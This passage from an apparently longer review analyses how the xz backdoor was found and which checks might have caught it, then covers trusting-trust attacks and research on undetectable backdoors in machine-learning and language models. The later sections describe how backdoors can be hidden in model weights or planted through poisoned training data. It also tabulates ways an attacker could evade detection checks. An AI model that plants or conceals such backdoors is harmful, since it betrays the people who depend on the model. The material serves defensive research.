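Freund wrote on LWN that finding the backdoor "really required a lot of coincidences". He happened to need a quiet machine while strangers were trying to log in to it with wrong usernames. He had also seen the Valgrind error and remembered it. A reader of his comment suggested that the discovery was partly due to botnets, networks of hijacked computers that constantly guess passwords. Schneier also thought that "we got really, really lucky".

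The hosts of a podcast from the computer company Oxide (2024), who interviewed Freund, gave more weight to his "penchant for digging into the details". Many people would have closed the noisy program, or blamed the last update, and gone back to their benchmark. His persistence mattered, but it could succeed only because several other things were in place:

- He was running Debian unstable, which had received the backdoor a month earlier. Test channels exist so that people like him meet faults before everyone else does.
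- He controlled the whole machine, and could profile any program on it and restart sshd as he liked.
- Once he suspected liblzma, he could compare the tarball with the repository, follow the odd line in the build script to the test files, and read the commits that had added them.

The backdoor was discovered because of how it behaved when it ran. Being able to read the source helped more in explaining the problem than in detecting it. Jones thought it very unlikely that Fedora would have found the code even after days of inspecting the tarball.

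Open bug reports had a mixed effect. Fedora's showed that something was wrong with xz 5.6.0 more than three weeks before the disclosure, but Jia Tan also learned from them what to repair. The packagers asked the maintainer about the problem, as they would with any upstream bug, and Jia Tan sent them a version that worked. Freund's own Valgrind error helped because he connected it with a second symptom that Jia Tan had not repaired.

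Somebody else might have found the backdoor later. At half a second per connection, a server rejecting 10,000 login attempts a day would have used about 85 minutes of processor time on them, and once Ubuntu and others had shipped the library, thousands of administrators could have noticed the slowdown. But Jia Tan had corrected the Valgrind errors within days of hearing about them, and could have made the search faster in the next release. The luck was therefore mostly that someone noticed while the code was still in test versions and still slow.

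### What one caught case reveals about the others

Schneier concludes from the lucky discovery that similar operations have probably succeeded before. The reasoning is sound if discoveries are rare, but it depends heavily on how rare they are. Suppose that attackers have made *N* attempts of this kind and that each has the same chance *p* of being caught, independently of the rest. The probability that exactly one comes to light is

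*P* = *N* × *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1)

If *p*, the chance that any one attempt is discovered, is 10 per cent, exactly one discovery is about four times as likely with ten attempts as with one (0.39 against 0.10). If *p* is 50 per cent, exactly one discovery is about fifty times as likely with one attempt as with ten (0.50 against 0.01). Cox believes that xz was the first serious known attack of this type on widely used open-source software, so a count of one discovery is reasonable, but nobody has a good estimate of *p*. It cannot be estimated from the xz case, since people know about that attack only because it was caught. The formula also treats all attempts as equally hard to find, although attackers differ in skill and more people look at some targets than at others.

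The case shows that an attacker could become a trusted maintainer, sign two malicious releases and get them into several distributions without any reviewer objecting. It is a poor guide to undiscovered backdoors, because a successful one would lack the faults that exposed this one. The backdoor made sshd take about fifty times as long to start. If its search had taken only a few milliseconds, sshd would probably not have stood out on Freund's machine.

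## Retrospective studies: which checks would have caught it

Freund needed a noisy benchmark and a good memory to find the backdoor. Developers and researchers have since looked for checks that would have worked without either, and they disagree about how much was possible. *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, a 2025 post by the consultant Otto Kekäläinen on the blog Optimized by Otto, explains how to audit Debian packages. The podcast Open Source Security (2025) interviewed Kekäläinen about the post and described the attack in its programme notes as nearly impossible to detect.

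### Comparing the tarball with the repository

The most obvious check is to compare the files in the release tarball with the repository's files for the same version. For xz 5.6.0, the differences would have included the altered build macro. One packager wrote on Debian's development list that they usually made this comparison and had assumed their colleagues had tools for it. They thought an automatic version might have kept the backdoor out of Debian. Another developer replied that the backdoor itself was already in Git.

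The list would also have contained many harmless files. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, mentions a proposal to add such a comparison to NixOS, the distribution he works on, but doubts that it would work in practice. He cites Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl and considers the differences a feature.

Distributions could avoid the comparison by building directly from the repository, but few did so when the backdoor appeared. Lins and colleagues looked at roughly 61 Debian packages that popular internet-facing servers depend on. Only 10 used the archive that the hosting site generates from the repository. About 42 used separately uploaded tarballs or another channel, and the researchers could not establish the origin of the other 9. Some projects have no public repository. The maintainer of Postfix, a mail server,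 has said that he would never want to share code before releasing it.

Malka prefers the generated archives because an attacker would have to break into GitHub to alter one. But Lins and colleagues point out that these archives carry no signature from the developer, so users have to trust the hosting site instead.

NixOS developers usually choose the archive generated from the repository, but they shipped the bad xz from Jia Tan's tarball. NixOS builds its basic tools in a fixed order from a very small starting set, and xz comes early because other source archives are compressed with it. Building xz from the repository requires Autoconf, and building Autoconf requires xz. The tarball avoids this circular dependency because it includes a ready-made configure script.

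Developers also disagreed about whether closing the gap between tarballs and Git would have stopped the attack. In the Debian mailing-list thread *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), Vincent Bernat argued that the attacker would simply have put the macro in Git. One respondent suggested that someone might have noticed it sooner there, since more developers now build and test from Git. kpcyrd, who had written a tool for tracing tarballs to their source, said that forcing a future Jia Tan to commit the code in public would be a win. In *New supply-chain security tool*, Bunk (2024) answered with a challenge, also sent to Debian's list, to find the malicious part of the macro unaided.

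Jia Tan committed two malicious binary files to Git but kept the readable macro out, presumably because it seemed more likely to attract attention there. This suggests that kpcyrd had a point. But the mismatch between the tarball and the repository also helped the investigation. The commenter mdeslaur argued on LWN that it made the code easy to spot, and doubted that anyone would have noticed the code in Git.

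### Rebuilding from one source or two

Distributions can use reproducible builds to detect tampering on their build machines, since a repeated build should match the original bit for bit. The Guix distribution has a "challenge" command that compares a user's own build with the one the distribution supplies. Bachmeyer (2024) explained in *GNU Coding Standards, automake, and the recent xz-utils backdoor* that this comparison would not have caught the backdoor, because both builds start from the same tarball and so either both contain it or neither does.

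One improvement is to make the tarball itself reproducible. Malka gives the example of PostgreSQL, where anyone can regenerate the release archive from the repository and compare it with the official one. Anyone who did this for xz with the same version of gettext would have generated the genuine macro, with serial number 3, and their archive would not have matched the official one. But the upstream project has to set this up, and by 2024 Jia Tan was making xz's releases.

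Malka's own proposal does not need the maintainer's cooperation. After NixOS has built its basic tools, it would build xz a second time, from GitHub's generated archive, and compare the result with the first build. If *B*(*s*) is the library built from source *s*, the rule is to raise an alarm when

*B*(tarball) ≠ *B*(repository).

The extra files in a legitimate tarball save work during the build but shouldn't change the resulting library, so comparing the built libraries avoids the harmless differences that clutter a file-by-file comparison. This method only works if xz builds reproducibly, which Malka says it does.

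However, the hidden script might have defeated the check on NixOS. It stopped unless it found signs of a Debian or RPM package build, so both NixOS builds would probably have been clean and identical. Debian or Fedora could have run the same comparison in their own packaging environments, where the two libraries would have differed. The check also depends on the attacker leaving the repository clean. luj.fr's *How NixOS could have detected the XZ supply-chain attack* (2025), a summary of Malka's work, refers to independently sourced tarballs, but Jia Tan could write to both sources and could have put the backdoor in both builds by committing the macro.

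### Watching the build and the running program

Other researchers have looked for behaviour that a legitimate build or program would not show. In *Build Code is Still Code*, Pappas and Gazzillo propose phase isolation, in which each stage of a build may touch only the files it needs. Their prototype, Foreman, is 177 lines of Python. A developer lists the command for each stage and the files it must not use. Foreman runs the stages in turn, records each file's last access time before and after each stage, and reports any forbidden file whose access time has changed.

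Pappas and Gazzillo ran Foreman on the compromised xz with one rule, which forbade compilation from accessing the test-file directory. Foreman gave two warnings, one for each of the files that held the backdoor, and the check required no knowledge of how those files were disguised. But they found that applying the same rule to the configure stage would cause dozens of false alarms, because that stage legitimately reads xz's test files. An attacker who knew about Foreman could therefore have unpacked the object during configure and left it somewhere that compilation was allowed to read. A developer compiling xz by hand might also have seen no warning, since the script edited the Makefile only in package builds.

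A commenter on LWN suggested a cruder way to find out which files a package needs, which was to keep deleting files and rebuilding until the result changed. On a Debian build of xz, deleting the two test files would have changed the library, but a person would still have had to ask why.

The tool in *Not In My Git Yard*, called Lily, examines the finished program. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli designed it to run on each new commit or release. It uses fuzzing to try many inputs and records which system calls each one causes. System calls are the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. If *P*(*x*) is the set of call types for input *x*, and *T* is a collection of ordinary test inputs, Lily reports *x* when both of these hold:

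- *P*<sub>new</sub>(*x*) differs from *P*<sub>new</sub>(*y*) for every *y* in *T*
- *P*<sub>old</sub>(*x*) differs from *P*<sub>new</sub>(*x*)

The first condition picks out behaviour that is unusual for the new version, and the second excludes anything the old version already did. The researchers tested Lily on 13 programs with planted backdoors, three copied from real attacks and ten synthetic. They ran each ten-minute test 20 times. They also tried to poison the collection *T* with 100 inputs that trigger the backdoor, so that Lily would treat the backdoor's behaviour as normal. A hardened mode discards inherited inputs that make the two versions behave differently.

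| | Single commits | Whole releases |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors detected | 90% | 83% |
| False alarms on honest changes | 0.2% | 4.3% |
| Backdoors detected after poisoning | 54% | 46% |
| Backdoors detected after poisoning, hardened mode | 90% | 84% |
| False alarms, hardened mode | 2.5% | 18% |

These are good results, but xz was not among the 13 programs, and Lily would almost certainly have missed its backdoor. Lily can detect a backdoor only if the fuzzer triggers it, and the fuzzer cannot produce the valid signature that the xz backdoor requires by trial and error. Kokkonis and colleagues acknowledge that cryptographic checks obstruct fuzzing, but argue that code the fuzzer never reaches would show up in coverage reports, which list the lines that tests have run. They suggest that this may be why the attackers switched off fuzzing in xz. But the xz backdoor arrived as a compiled object,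 so a coverage report would have had no source lines to mark as unreached.

### Scoring projects and contributors

Checks on files and programs take time, and distributions package thousands of projects, so some researchers have tried to find the projects or people that deserve a closer look. Yan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based Quantitative Framework for Evaluating High-Stealthy Backdoor Risks*, scored 66 important Debian packages that had public GitHub repositories. A program counted things such as binary files and dependent packages. A language model, GPT-4o, judged matters that need reading, such as whether a proposed change did what its description said. The overall risk score is

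*R* = 0.3 *D* + 0.2 *P* + 0.3 *C* + 0.2 *A*,

where *D* measures how much other software depends on the project, *P* how easily it could hide a payload, *C* how weak its community's review and promotion rules are, and *A* how risky its automated workflows are.

In the case study, xz got the maximum of 1.0 on three measures, because important packages depend on it, it includes binary test files, and it doesn't use Dependabot, a GitHub tool that keeps a project's dependencies up to date. Yan and colleagues treat the weak workflow settings as a factor in activating the backdoor, but GitHub's workflows played no part, because the hidden script ran in the distributions' package builds.

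The community score is also less striking than one might expect. xz scored 0.21 for popularity, 0.58 for review and 0.64 for how easily a newcomer could gain power. With the published weights this gives

*C* = 0.2 × 0.21 + 0.4 × 0.58 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.53,

which is about the middle of the scale, although the takeover of the project was the part of the attack that inspired this measure. Binary test files do not single out xz either, because 23 of the 66 packages have them. Yan and colleagues changed the weights slightly and tried other language models, and the ranking hardly moved. This shows that the score is stable, but with one known attack they cannot show that a high score predicts one. The score could still help a distribution decide which 20 packages to audit first.

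Besides comparing Jia Tan's commits and writing style, Welsh and colleagues built a network linking each developer to the files they had changed, and calculated Jia Tan's centrality, a measure of importance in a network. It peaked during the takeover and again around the time of the backdoor. They propose monitoring such measures continuously and testing the files where a developer's influence and relationships with colleagues both change sharply. They have not yet set the thresholds, which would have to be based on observations of normal projects. Centrality also rises whenever a volunteer takes over from a tired maintainer, so an alarm based on it would often flag honest successors.

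Kokkonis and colleagues report that an earlier detector, which Ganz and colleagues trained to spot unusual contributor behaviour in Git histories, caught 15 of 19 attacks with an average false alarm rate of 10.75 per cent. At that rate, it would have raised about 110 false alarms on the 1,020 xz commits that Przymus and Durieux collected, compared with about two at Lily's rate. An unpaid maintainer would probably have stopped reading the warnings long before the real one.

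### Official guidelines and three attacks

Hamer, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Chain*, analysed 106 reports on three incidents: xz, the SolarWinds break-in, and Log4j, a logging library whose accidental flaw attackers exploited in 2021. They wanted to find out which of the many security tasks recommended to organisations would have mattered. They sorted the attackers' actions into techniques from a standard catalogue and found 35 in the xz case. They then used four methods, one of which used a language model, to link techniques to 73 tasks from ten guidelines, and kept a link when at least three methods agreed.

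For each guideline they calculated two percentages. Coverage is the share of its tasks that counter at least one technique in the attack. Completeness is the share of all the useful tasks that the guideline contains. The results for xz include these:

| Guideline | Coverage | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| NIST 800-161 (US government) | 45% | 69% |
| Secure Software Development Framework (US government) | 46% | 59% |
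| Self-attestation form for US government suppliers | 48% | 48% |
| OpenSSF Scorecard (open-source foundation) | 44% | 14% |
| SLSA (industry) | 33% | 7% |
| All ten combined | 32% | 90% |

Even an organisation that followed all ten guidelines would have missed three useful tasks: supporting open-source projects with money or staff, scanning development and build environments for anomalies, and arranging incident-response partnerships. The guidelines' advice on updating dependencies also left out staged releases, in which new versions reach a few users first. Hamer and colleagues credit this practice with limiting the damage from xz in distributions such as Debian.

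The study counts the techniques that each task could counter in principle and leaves how well the tasks work to later research. This matters most for its top recommendation, role-based access control, which gives each person only the rights their job requires. It scored 90, from three attacks multiplied by 30 techniques. Jia Tan's job required the right to commit code and publish releases, so the rule alone would not have kept them out. A stricter version could require a second person to approve each release, but xz had only two maintainers, one of whom was the attacker.

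### Vetting contributors or contributions

Two days after the disclosure, Russ Allbery and a critic who posts as pizza argued on LWN about what people could reasonably have checked. Allbery, writing as rra (2024) in *A few relevant quotes*, argued for inspecting contributors' work and against checking their background or citizenship. He thought such checks would not reliably expose a patient impostor and would exclude many trustworthy people. When the test files arrived, a reviewer could have asked where they came from and how to regenerate them, and had the generating scripts added to the repository. He also wanted a tool to verify every release against the Git tree, because if only a new maintainer's first release were checked, an attacker could wait until the second.

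pizza answered that Allbery had changed the subject from vetting contributors to vetting contributions. More checking would also mean more work for the people who already had too little time. If a project recruited helpers to share the load, pizza asked, how long would it have to vet them, since "Apparently 2.5 years is no longer enough"?

Allbery accepted that nobody could detect a person who behaved well for years before attacking, but thought this attacker had not been careful enough to survive close checking of contributions. He pointed to the sock puppets, the test files and commit messages that misdescribed the changes, though he admitted he would probably have missed them himself. pizza replied that people recognised the sock puppets only afterwards, since every contributor starts as a newcomer, and that pizza's own projects contained test files that would look mysterious to outsiders.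 pizza argued that honest and hostile contributors differ in intent but look the same at first. Another commenter, jafd, objected that newcomers who suddenly campaign to replace a maintainer are very likely sock puppets. pizza said that such demands were becoming normal in popular projects.

pizza's argument is stronger against judging people. Allbery described the warning signs as coming well before the two-and-a-half-year mark, but this is true only of the sock puppets. Jia Tan committed the malicious test files after about two years and four months, one day before releasing 5.6.0. By then the only person with a clear duty to question them was Collin, who trusted Jia Tan and was taking a break from the internet.

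Allbery's argument is stronger when it comes to the files, because a request to regenerate them does not require a judgement about intent. Lins and colleagues recommend the same practice. They would store the commands that create test files in the repository and run them when the tests start. For the second test file, the one with the compiled object, Jia Tan claimed to have used random data. A generator that starts from a 64-bit seed can produce at most 2^64 different outputs. The hidden data in version 5.6.1 was 33,707 bytes, or 269,656 bits, long. Treating the outputs as random, the chance that any seed would reproduce it is at most

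2^64 / 2^269,656 = 2^−269,592.

Jia Tan therefore could not have supplied a short, honest-looking generator for that file. The script would have had to contain the payload as a large unexplained block of data, which a reviewer could have seen.

The rule would be hard to apply everywhere, however. Many of xz's older test files were made by hand. Developers could describe many of these as a short list of changes to a valid file, but projects often keep damaged files that users have sent in with bug reports, and no script can recreate those.

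*S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) reports a meeting of 12 participants from six US government agencies. Some described organisations that verify the identity of every open-source maintainer they depend on. Other participants thought this contrary to the nature of open source, where reputation takes the place of a name. One complained that hardly anyone reviews open-source code. Lins and colleagues suggest an electronic identity check when someone becomes a maintainer, similar to the in-person meetings at which Debian's developers confirm each other's identity. They note that attackers can steal identities or bribe their owners, and that publishing the names of people who write privacy tools could endanger them.

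### What a different attacker would have done

Almost all of these studies began with the xz attack and asked what would have exposed it. A check can catch the attack because its designer already knew where to look, as Pappas and Gazzillo did when they forbade compilation from reading the test directory. Yan and colleagues chose their weights partly with xz in mind, and Welsh and colleagues examined no other project. Lily is a partial exception because its designers also tested it on other backdoors and on ways to evade it, although ten of the 13 backdoors were synthetic and came from their own group's benchmark. A commenter on LWN warned early on against focusing too much on the details of this one attack.

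Jia Tan adapted to the checks that existed in 2024, and would presumably have adapted to others. The table lists a plausible response to each check and what that response would have required. Nobody has tested these inferences.

| Check | How the attacker could have responded | Extra cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing tarball with repository, or builds from both | Commit the altered macro to Git | Readable malicious code in the public history, under a name and date |
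| Isolating the stages of the build | Unpack the object during configure | More activity in a build script that people can read |
| Fuzzing for unusual behaviour | Use a keyed trigger | None, since the backdoor already had one |
| Regenerating test files from scripts | Send the payload as a sample file from a supposed user | Another false identity and a believable bug to go with it |
| Watching for unusual contributors | Work more slowly and take over less | More months of unpaid work |

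An attacker could also commit an ordinary-looking bug and exploit it later, without using hidden files. Participants at the government summit suggested that the attacker could copy a flaw from the public catalogue of common programming weaknesses and then call it a known mistake. None of the checks on tarballs, builds or test files would catch such a bug. The attacker would lose one advantage of the xz backdoor, though, because anyone who found the bug could exploit it.

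Even so, some of the checks would have made the attack harder. Requiring the release tarball to match the repository would have forced Jia Tan to commit the malicious build code publicly, which they had evidently avoided. Regenerating test files would have removed the most convenient hiding place, even if no reviewer was suspicious. Comparing builds from two sources is automatic and produces few false alarms, so it probably gives the most protection for the least human work. Contributor scores add less, because they rely on behaviour that an attacker can change and that honest volunteers share.

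Isolating libraries would limit an attack that had already passed every check. Lins and colleagues describe how Android moved its media code into separate processes with few privileges after a serious flaw was found there, and how browsers isolate many of their parts the same way. If liblzma had run in its own process, it could not have altered sshd's table of function addresses. Isolation slows programs somewhat, but the main obstacle is the design work, which each project has had to do largely for itself.

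### Which checks projects have adopted

Most of the measures in use are simple. PostgreSQL's reproducible tarballs and OpenSSH's practice of keeping generated files in Git both let outsiders check a release against its source. *Towards reproducible minimal source code tarballs* describes Josefsson's attempt to release tarballs of Libntlm, a small authentication library, that contain only source files and are generated directly from Git. Debian's packaging tools can also import code directly from an upstream Git repository, but each packager decides whether to do so.

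Some participants at the government summit said that organisations were adopting hermetic builds, which block access to everything on the host machine except the declared inputs. Hermetic builds would not have stopped the xz backdoor, because the test files that hid it were among the declared inputs. One participant also described delaying updates by a day to several weeks so that others find any faults first. pnpm, a package manager for JavaScript, has a setting for this. A two-week delay would have kept out version 5.6.0 until 9 March, the day Jia Tan released 5.6.1, and a five-week delay would have kept out both versions until after Freund's report. But a delay works only if someone else installs the new version in the meantime and examines it closely.

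Foreman is still a prototype. Kokkonis and colleagues have published Lily's code, but they leave trials on live projects to future work because these would need maintainers' cooperation and years of observation.

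## Theory: backdoors that inspection cannot find

The checks proposed after the xz attack look for something that a person or program could in principle see in the source code, the tarball or the build. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture, describes a backdoor that leaves nothing to see in the source code. Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, gave the lecture in 1983, according to Coffee (2004), in *Reflections on Thompsons Reflections*.

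### A compiler that reinserts its own backdoor

A compiler translates source code into machine code. The C compiler is itself a C program, so people compile each new version with an older compiled copy.

Thompson began with a program that prints an exact copy of its own source. Such a program can include any amount of extra text and reproduce that too. He then showed that a compiler can retain information that no longer appears in its source. To add support for the symbol \v, for a vertical tab, a programmer first writes its character code, 11, into the compiler's source, compiles it and installs the result. The programmer can then replace the 11 with \v, because the installed compiler already translates \v to 11. From then on, the source defines \v only in terms of itself, and the number exists only in the compiled file.

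The attack combines these ideas:

1. Thompson changed the compiler so that, when it compiled the Unix login program, it produced a version that also accepted a password he knew.
2. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second change. When the compiler compiled its own source, it inserted both changes into the result.
3. He could then compile this version once, install it as the official compiler and delete both changes from the source.

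Every later compiler built from clean source with the official compiler would also have the backdoor, and so would every login program it compiled. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He had read of the idea in an Air Force review of Multics, an earlier operating system.

Jia Tan's scripts and test files were available to anyone who knew where to look, but even a perfect review of every line of source code would not reveal the backdoor in Thompson's compiler. That compiler has to recognise its own source code to pass the backdoor on, however, so a large enough rewrite of the code could stop the backdoor from spreading.

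### The same attack without a compiler

Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, removed this weakness by using GNU strip, a tool that never reads source code. Strip deletes symbols and other unneeded information from compiled programs, and NixOS runs it on almost everything it builds, including new copies of strip. The researchers tampered with the copy of strip in the seed of about twenty prebuilt programs from which NixOS builds its basic tools.

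Whenever the tampered strip processed a newly compiled strip, it appended its malicious code to the file and changed the program's start address. The new copy ran the added code first and then worked normally, so it could infect the next copy. The last copy in the chain contained no reference to the seed, but it still infected the packages that NixOS built with it.

The researchers built a complete graphical installer this way, using a harmless payload that printed a message. Of the 3,791 programs they could run from the command line, 3,790 printed it. The exception was Firefox, whose build instructions don't run `strip`. Every package built, and none of the installer's functional tests failed.

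Rebuilding from the same seed does not expose this attack, just as rebuilding from the same tarball would not have exposed the xz backdoor. Diverse double-compiling, a known defence against Thompson's attack, builds the compiler with a second, independent compiler and checks that the results agree. This leaves strip unchanged, so both results would contain the payload. A smaller seed helps more, and the Guix distribution has reduced its own to a few hundred bytes, from which it builds everything else.

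The attacker would still have to get a tampered seed accepted, and the prototype's payload is easy to find in the compiled files. Someone who distrusts the source can examine the machine code, as analysts did with liblzma. Users of a model have no readable source, so they would have to find any backdoor in the weights.

### A hired trainer and two kinds of inspection

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies this question mathematically. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The bank can test the model's accuracy on applications it has held back. But with a secret key, the company can make the model approve any application by altering it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount. The company could sell this service to applicants.

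An honest training procedure produces a model *h*. The dishonest one produces a model *h̃* and a key. With the key, its owner can turn any input *x* into a nearby input *x′* for which the model gives the opposite answer:

*h̃*(*x′*) = −*h̃*(*x*)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell which procedure a model came from. If *A* is a test that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor, then for every efficient *A* the difference

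|Pr[*A*(*h*) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*h̃*) = 1]|

must be negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/*n* as the security setting *n* grows. Efficient means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

The definition has two main versions. In black-box undetectability, the test can only submit inputs and see the outputs. In the white-box version, it receives the complete model, including the weights. Both versions compare the suspect model with what honest training would have produced, so the result depends on which training procedure counts as honest.

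### A signature check inside a model

The black-box construction works for any model. Goldwasser and colleagues introduce it with a simple checksum. They divide the input into *n* groups of numbers and choose a secret bit for each group, which sets whether the group must contain an odd or even number of non-negative values. The backdoor opens if every group meets its condition. An ordinary input passes with probability 2^−*n*, but someone who knows the bits can make any input pass by changing at most *n* signs. This checksum is flawed because a person who collects enough triggered inputs can work out the secret bits.

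A digital signature solves this problem. The altered model treats its input as three parts: *w*, which is most of the input, a single bit *y*, and *n* bits *σ* that may hold a signature. It contains a public key *vk* and computes

*h̃*(*w*, *y*, *σ*) = (−1)^*y* if Verify(*vk*, (*w*, *y*), *σ*) accepts, and *h*(*w*, *y*, *σ*) otherwise.

To use the backdoor, the attacker chooses the answer *y*, signs *w* and *y* with the private key, and writes the signature into the input. This changes at most *n* + 1 bits, which would be 913 with the 114-byte signatures used in the xz backdoor. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so a signature would fit in the lowest bits of those values, but a short loan form would hardly have room.

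The altered model and the original give different answers only on inputs that contain a valid signature. A tester who found such an input would have forged a signature, which is assumed to be infeasible. Every efficient tester therefore sees identical answers from the two models. This proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography already depends on the same assumption.

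Goldwasser and colleagues call a second property non-replicability. Someone who has seen many triggered inputs, even triggered versions of inputs they chose, is no better able to make another, because each new input needs a new signature.

Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the check from people who read the weights, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes it as easy to discover by inspection. Further training may not remove it, however. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rebuild a network as three parallel copies with a majority vote, so that slightly changing any single weight never changes the output. Gradient descent, the usual training method, then has no direction to move in and leaves the network exactly as it was. A customer who tried to fine-tune such a network would probably become suspicious when nothing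 changed.

### How it compares with xz

The xz backdoor did almost the same thing at each step.

| Step | xz | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Where the trigger travels | In a key that the client sends at login | In parts of the input that can change unnoticed |
| What the signature covers | Message type, command and the server's host key | The rest of the input and the desired answer |
| Where the public key is | In liblzma's instructions | In the weights |
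| If the signature is valid | The server runs a command or opens a login | The model gives the attacker's answer |
| If it is not | OpenSSL's real function handles the key | The original model answers |
| If someone copies a trigger | It presumably works again on the same server | It works on every copy of the model, but only as the same input |

Testing the model would miss the backdoor for the same reason that scanning SSH servers would have missed the infected ones. In both cases, someone who has the file can find the check that guards the backdoor but cannot trigger the backdoor.

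The theorem covers only a model's answers, not the running time and processor use that Freund noticed in sshd. A network would be harder to catch this way, because it normally does the same arithmetic for every input, so a trigger would not slow it down. The added check would make the whole model slightly larger and slower, but the bank never sees the original model to compare it with, whereas Freund could compare two versions of the library.

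### Hiding a backdoor from someone who reads the weights

For white-box undetectability, Goldwasser and colleagues turned to a restricted kind of training called random Fourier features. The network has one hidden layer, whose weights *g*<sub>i</sub> are random numbers from a normal distribution and never change. Training sets only the final weights *w*<sub>i</sub>. With random shifts *b*<sub>i</sub>, the model's answer is

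*h*(*x*) = sign( Σ *w*<sub>i</sub> cos(2π(⟨*g*<sub>i</sub>, *x*⟩ + *b*<sub>i</sub>)) ),

where ⟨*g*<sub>i</sub>, *x*⟩ multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results.

The dishonest trainer picks a secret vector *s* and draws each *g*<sub>i</sub> so that ⟨*g*<sub>i</sub>, *s*⟩ is extremely close to a whole number plus one half. To trigger the backdoor, the trainer adds *s* to the input. This shifts every cosine's argument by almost exactly an odd multiple of π, which reverses the sign of each cosine and therefore of the sum and the answer. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and cheats only in choosing the random numbers.

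Along the direction of *s*, the weights lie in thin, evenly spaced layers, but in other directions they look like ordinary random numbers. Distinguishing these weights from truly random ones would mean solving the Continuous Learning With Errors problem, which is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). The theorem assumes that even quantum computers cannot find such vectors efficiently, and much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same assumption. A second version, for networks with a different hidden layer, relies on the difficulty of detecting a slight excess of variation in one hidden direction (sparse PCA).

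This backdoor is not protected against copying. Anyone who sees the same input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to get *s*, and can then trigger the backdoor on any input. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether ordinary training could produce a backdoor with both properties.

The key may also be less useful than it seems. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, note that for this kind of network, an outsider with an efficient algorithm but no key can find stronger misleading inputs than the key's owner can. In that case the backdoor is hidden but gives its owner no special power.

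Their own construction does give the owner such power, and it works in deeper networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix *A* that turns *n* input numbers into a smaller number *m*, the later layers must neither exaggerate nor flatten differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers. The trainer chooses a secret vector *z* of plus and minus ones, then draws *A* so that *Az* is almost zero. Adding *z* to any input then barely changes the output, so the owner can make two quite different inputs give nearly the same output. This could get something past a filter, for instance, but the owner cannot freely choose the output.

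Honestly generated random matrices almost always have such vectors too, but finding one is infeasible. The dishonest trainer knows one in advance. Even a tester with unlimited computing power can gain an advantage of only about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors. For that advantage to fall to 1 per cent, the first layer would have to compress its input roughly 10,000-fold, far more than most practical networks do.

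### Whether the theorems reach today's models

Training a large language model changes all its weights, including those in a first layer that an attacker had carefully arranged. Goldwasser and colleagues ask whether a hidden backdoor could survive such training, but do not answer the question.

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and Karbasi (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, extend the theory to language models by a different route, indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that two versions that compute the same thing look alike. For language models they also need steganographic functions, which hide a message inside ordinary-looking text. But as Bogdanov and colleagues point out, the honest networks in this construction must also contain scrambled programs, and the method is far too slow for practical use. A publisher might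 scramble a model to protect trade secrets, but scrambling an open-weight model would be odd.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, came closer to ordinary models by starting with trained image classifiers. They added a faint pattern to the weights of the last layers and covered it with random noise. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, the backdoor worked in more than 93 per cent of attempts, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing. The researchers also proved that telling the backdoored model from a clean one with the same kind of noise is as hard as sparse PCA.

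Eggen and colleagues object that the comparison is with an artificial model, because nobody normally publishes weights with added noise. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector should accept any model that does its job and has no planted trigger, including the noisy one. This is reasonable for a detector that must never accuse an honest publisher, but the theorem does not rule out a cautious user rejecting all noisy weights and accepting some false alarms. Eggen and colleagues avoid the noise by strengthening a direction inside the network that already separates two classes of image. They conjecture that this is undetectable but do not prove it.

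Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a result on language models that favours the defender. It concerns backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. To install such a backdoor, training has to learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, as a cryptographic check should be, the poisoning fails too.

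Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and the attacker used a secret rule to decide which lists were triggers. When the rule depended on one secret position, the attacked models applied it to new lists with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's models with 85 to 93 per cent. When the rule combined all 16 positions using secret multipliers, both groups of models scored about 50 per cent, which is chance. The attacked models had memorised many of their training examples without learning the rule.

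The theorem assumes that the defender already has representative examples of triggers, and getting them may be the hardest part. Nobody outside the attack had a working xz trigger, for example. The theorem also does not apply to a publisher who edits the weights directly or manipulates the random numbers used in training. It is therefore most useful against an outsider who slips examples into someone else's training data, although a hostile publisher would be the closer counterpart of Jia Tan.

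No theorem yet shows that an attacker can hide a backdoor in a conventionally trained large language model from everyone who reads its weights, or that a defender can always find one. Eggen and colleagues mention a construction that builds cryptographic functions into a language model's weights so that no efficient search can find the trigger. The construction does not fully hide that the weights contain something unusual.

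### Removing a backdoor without finding it

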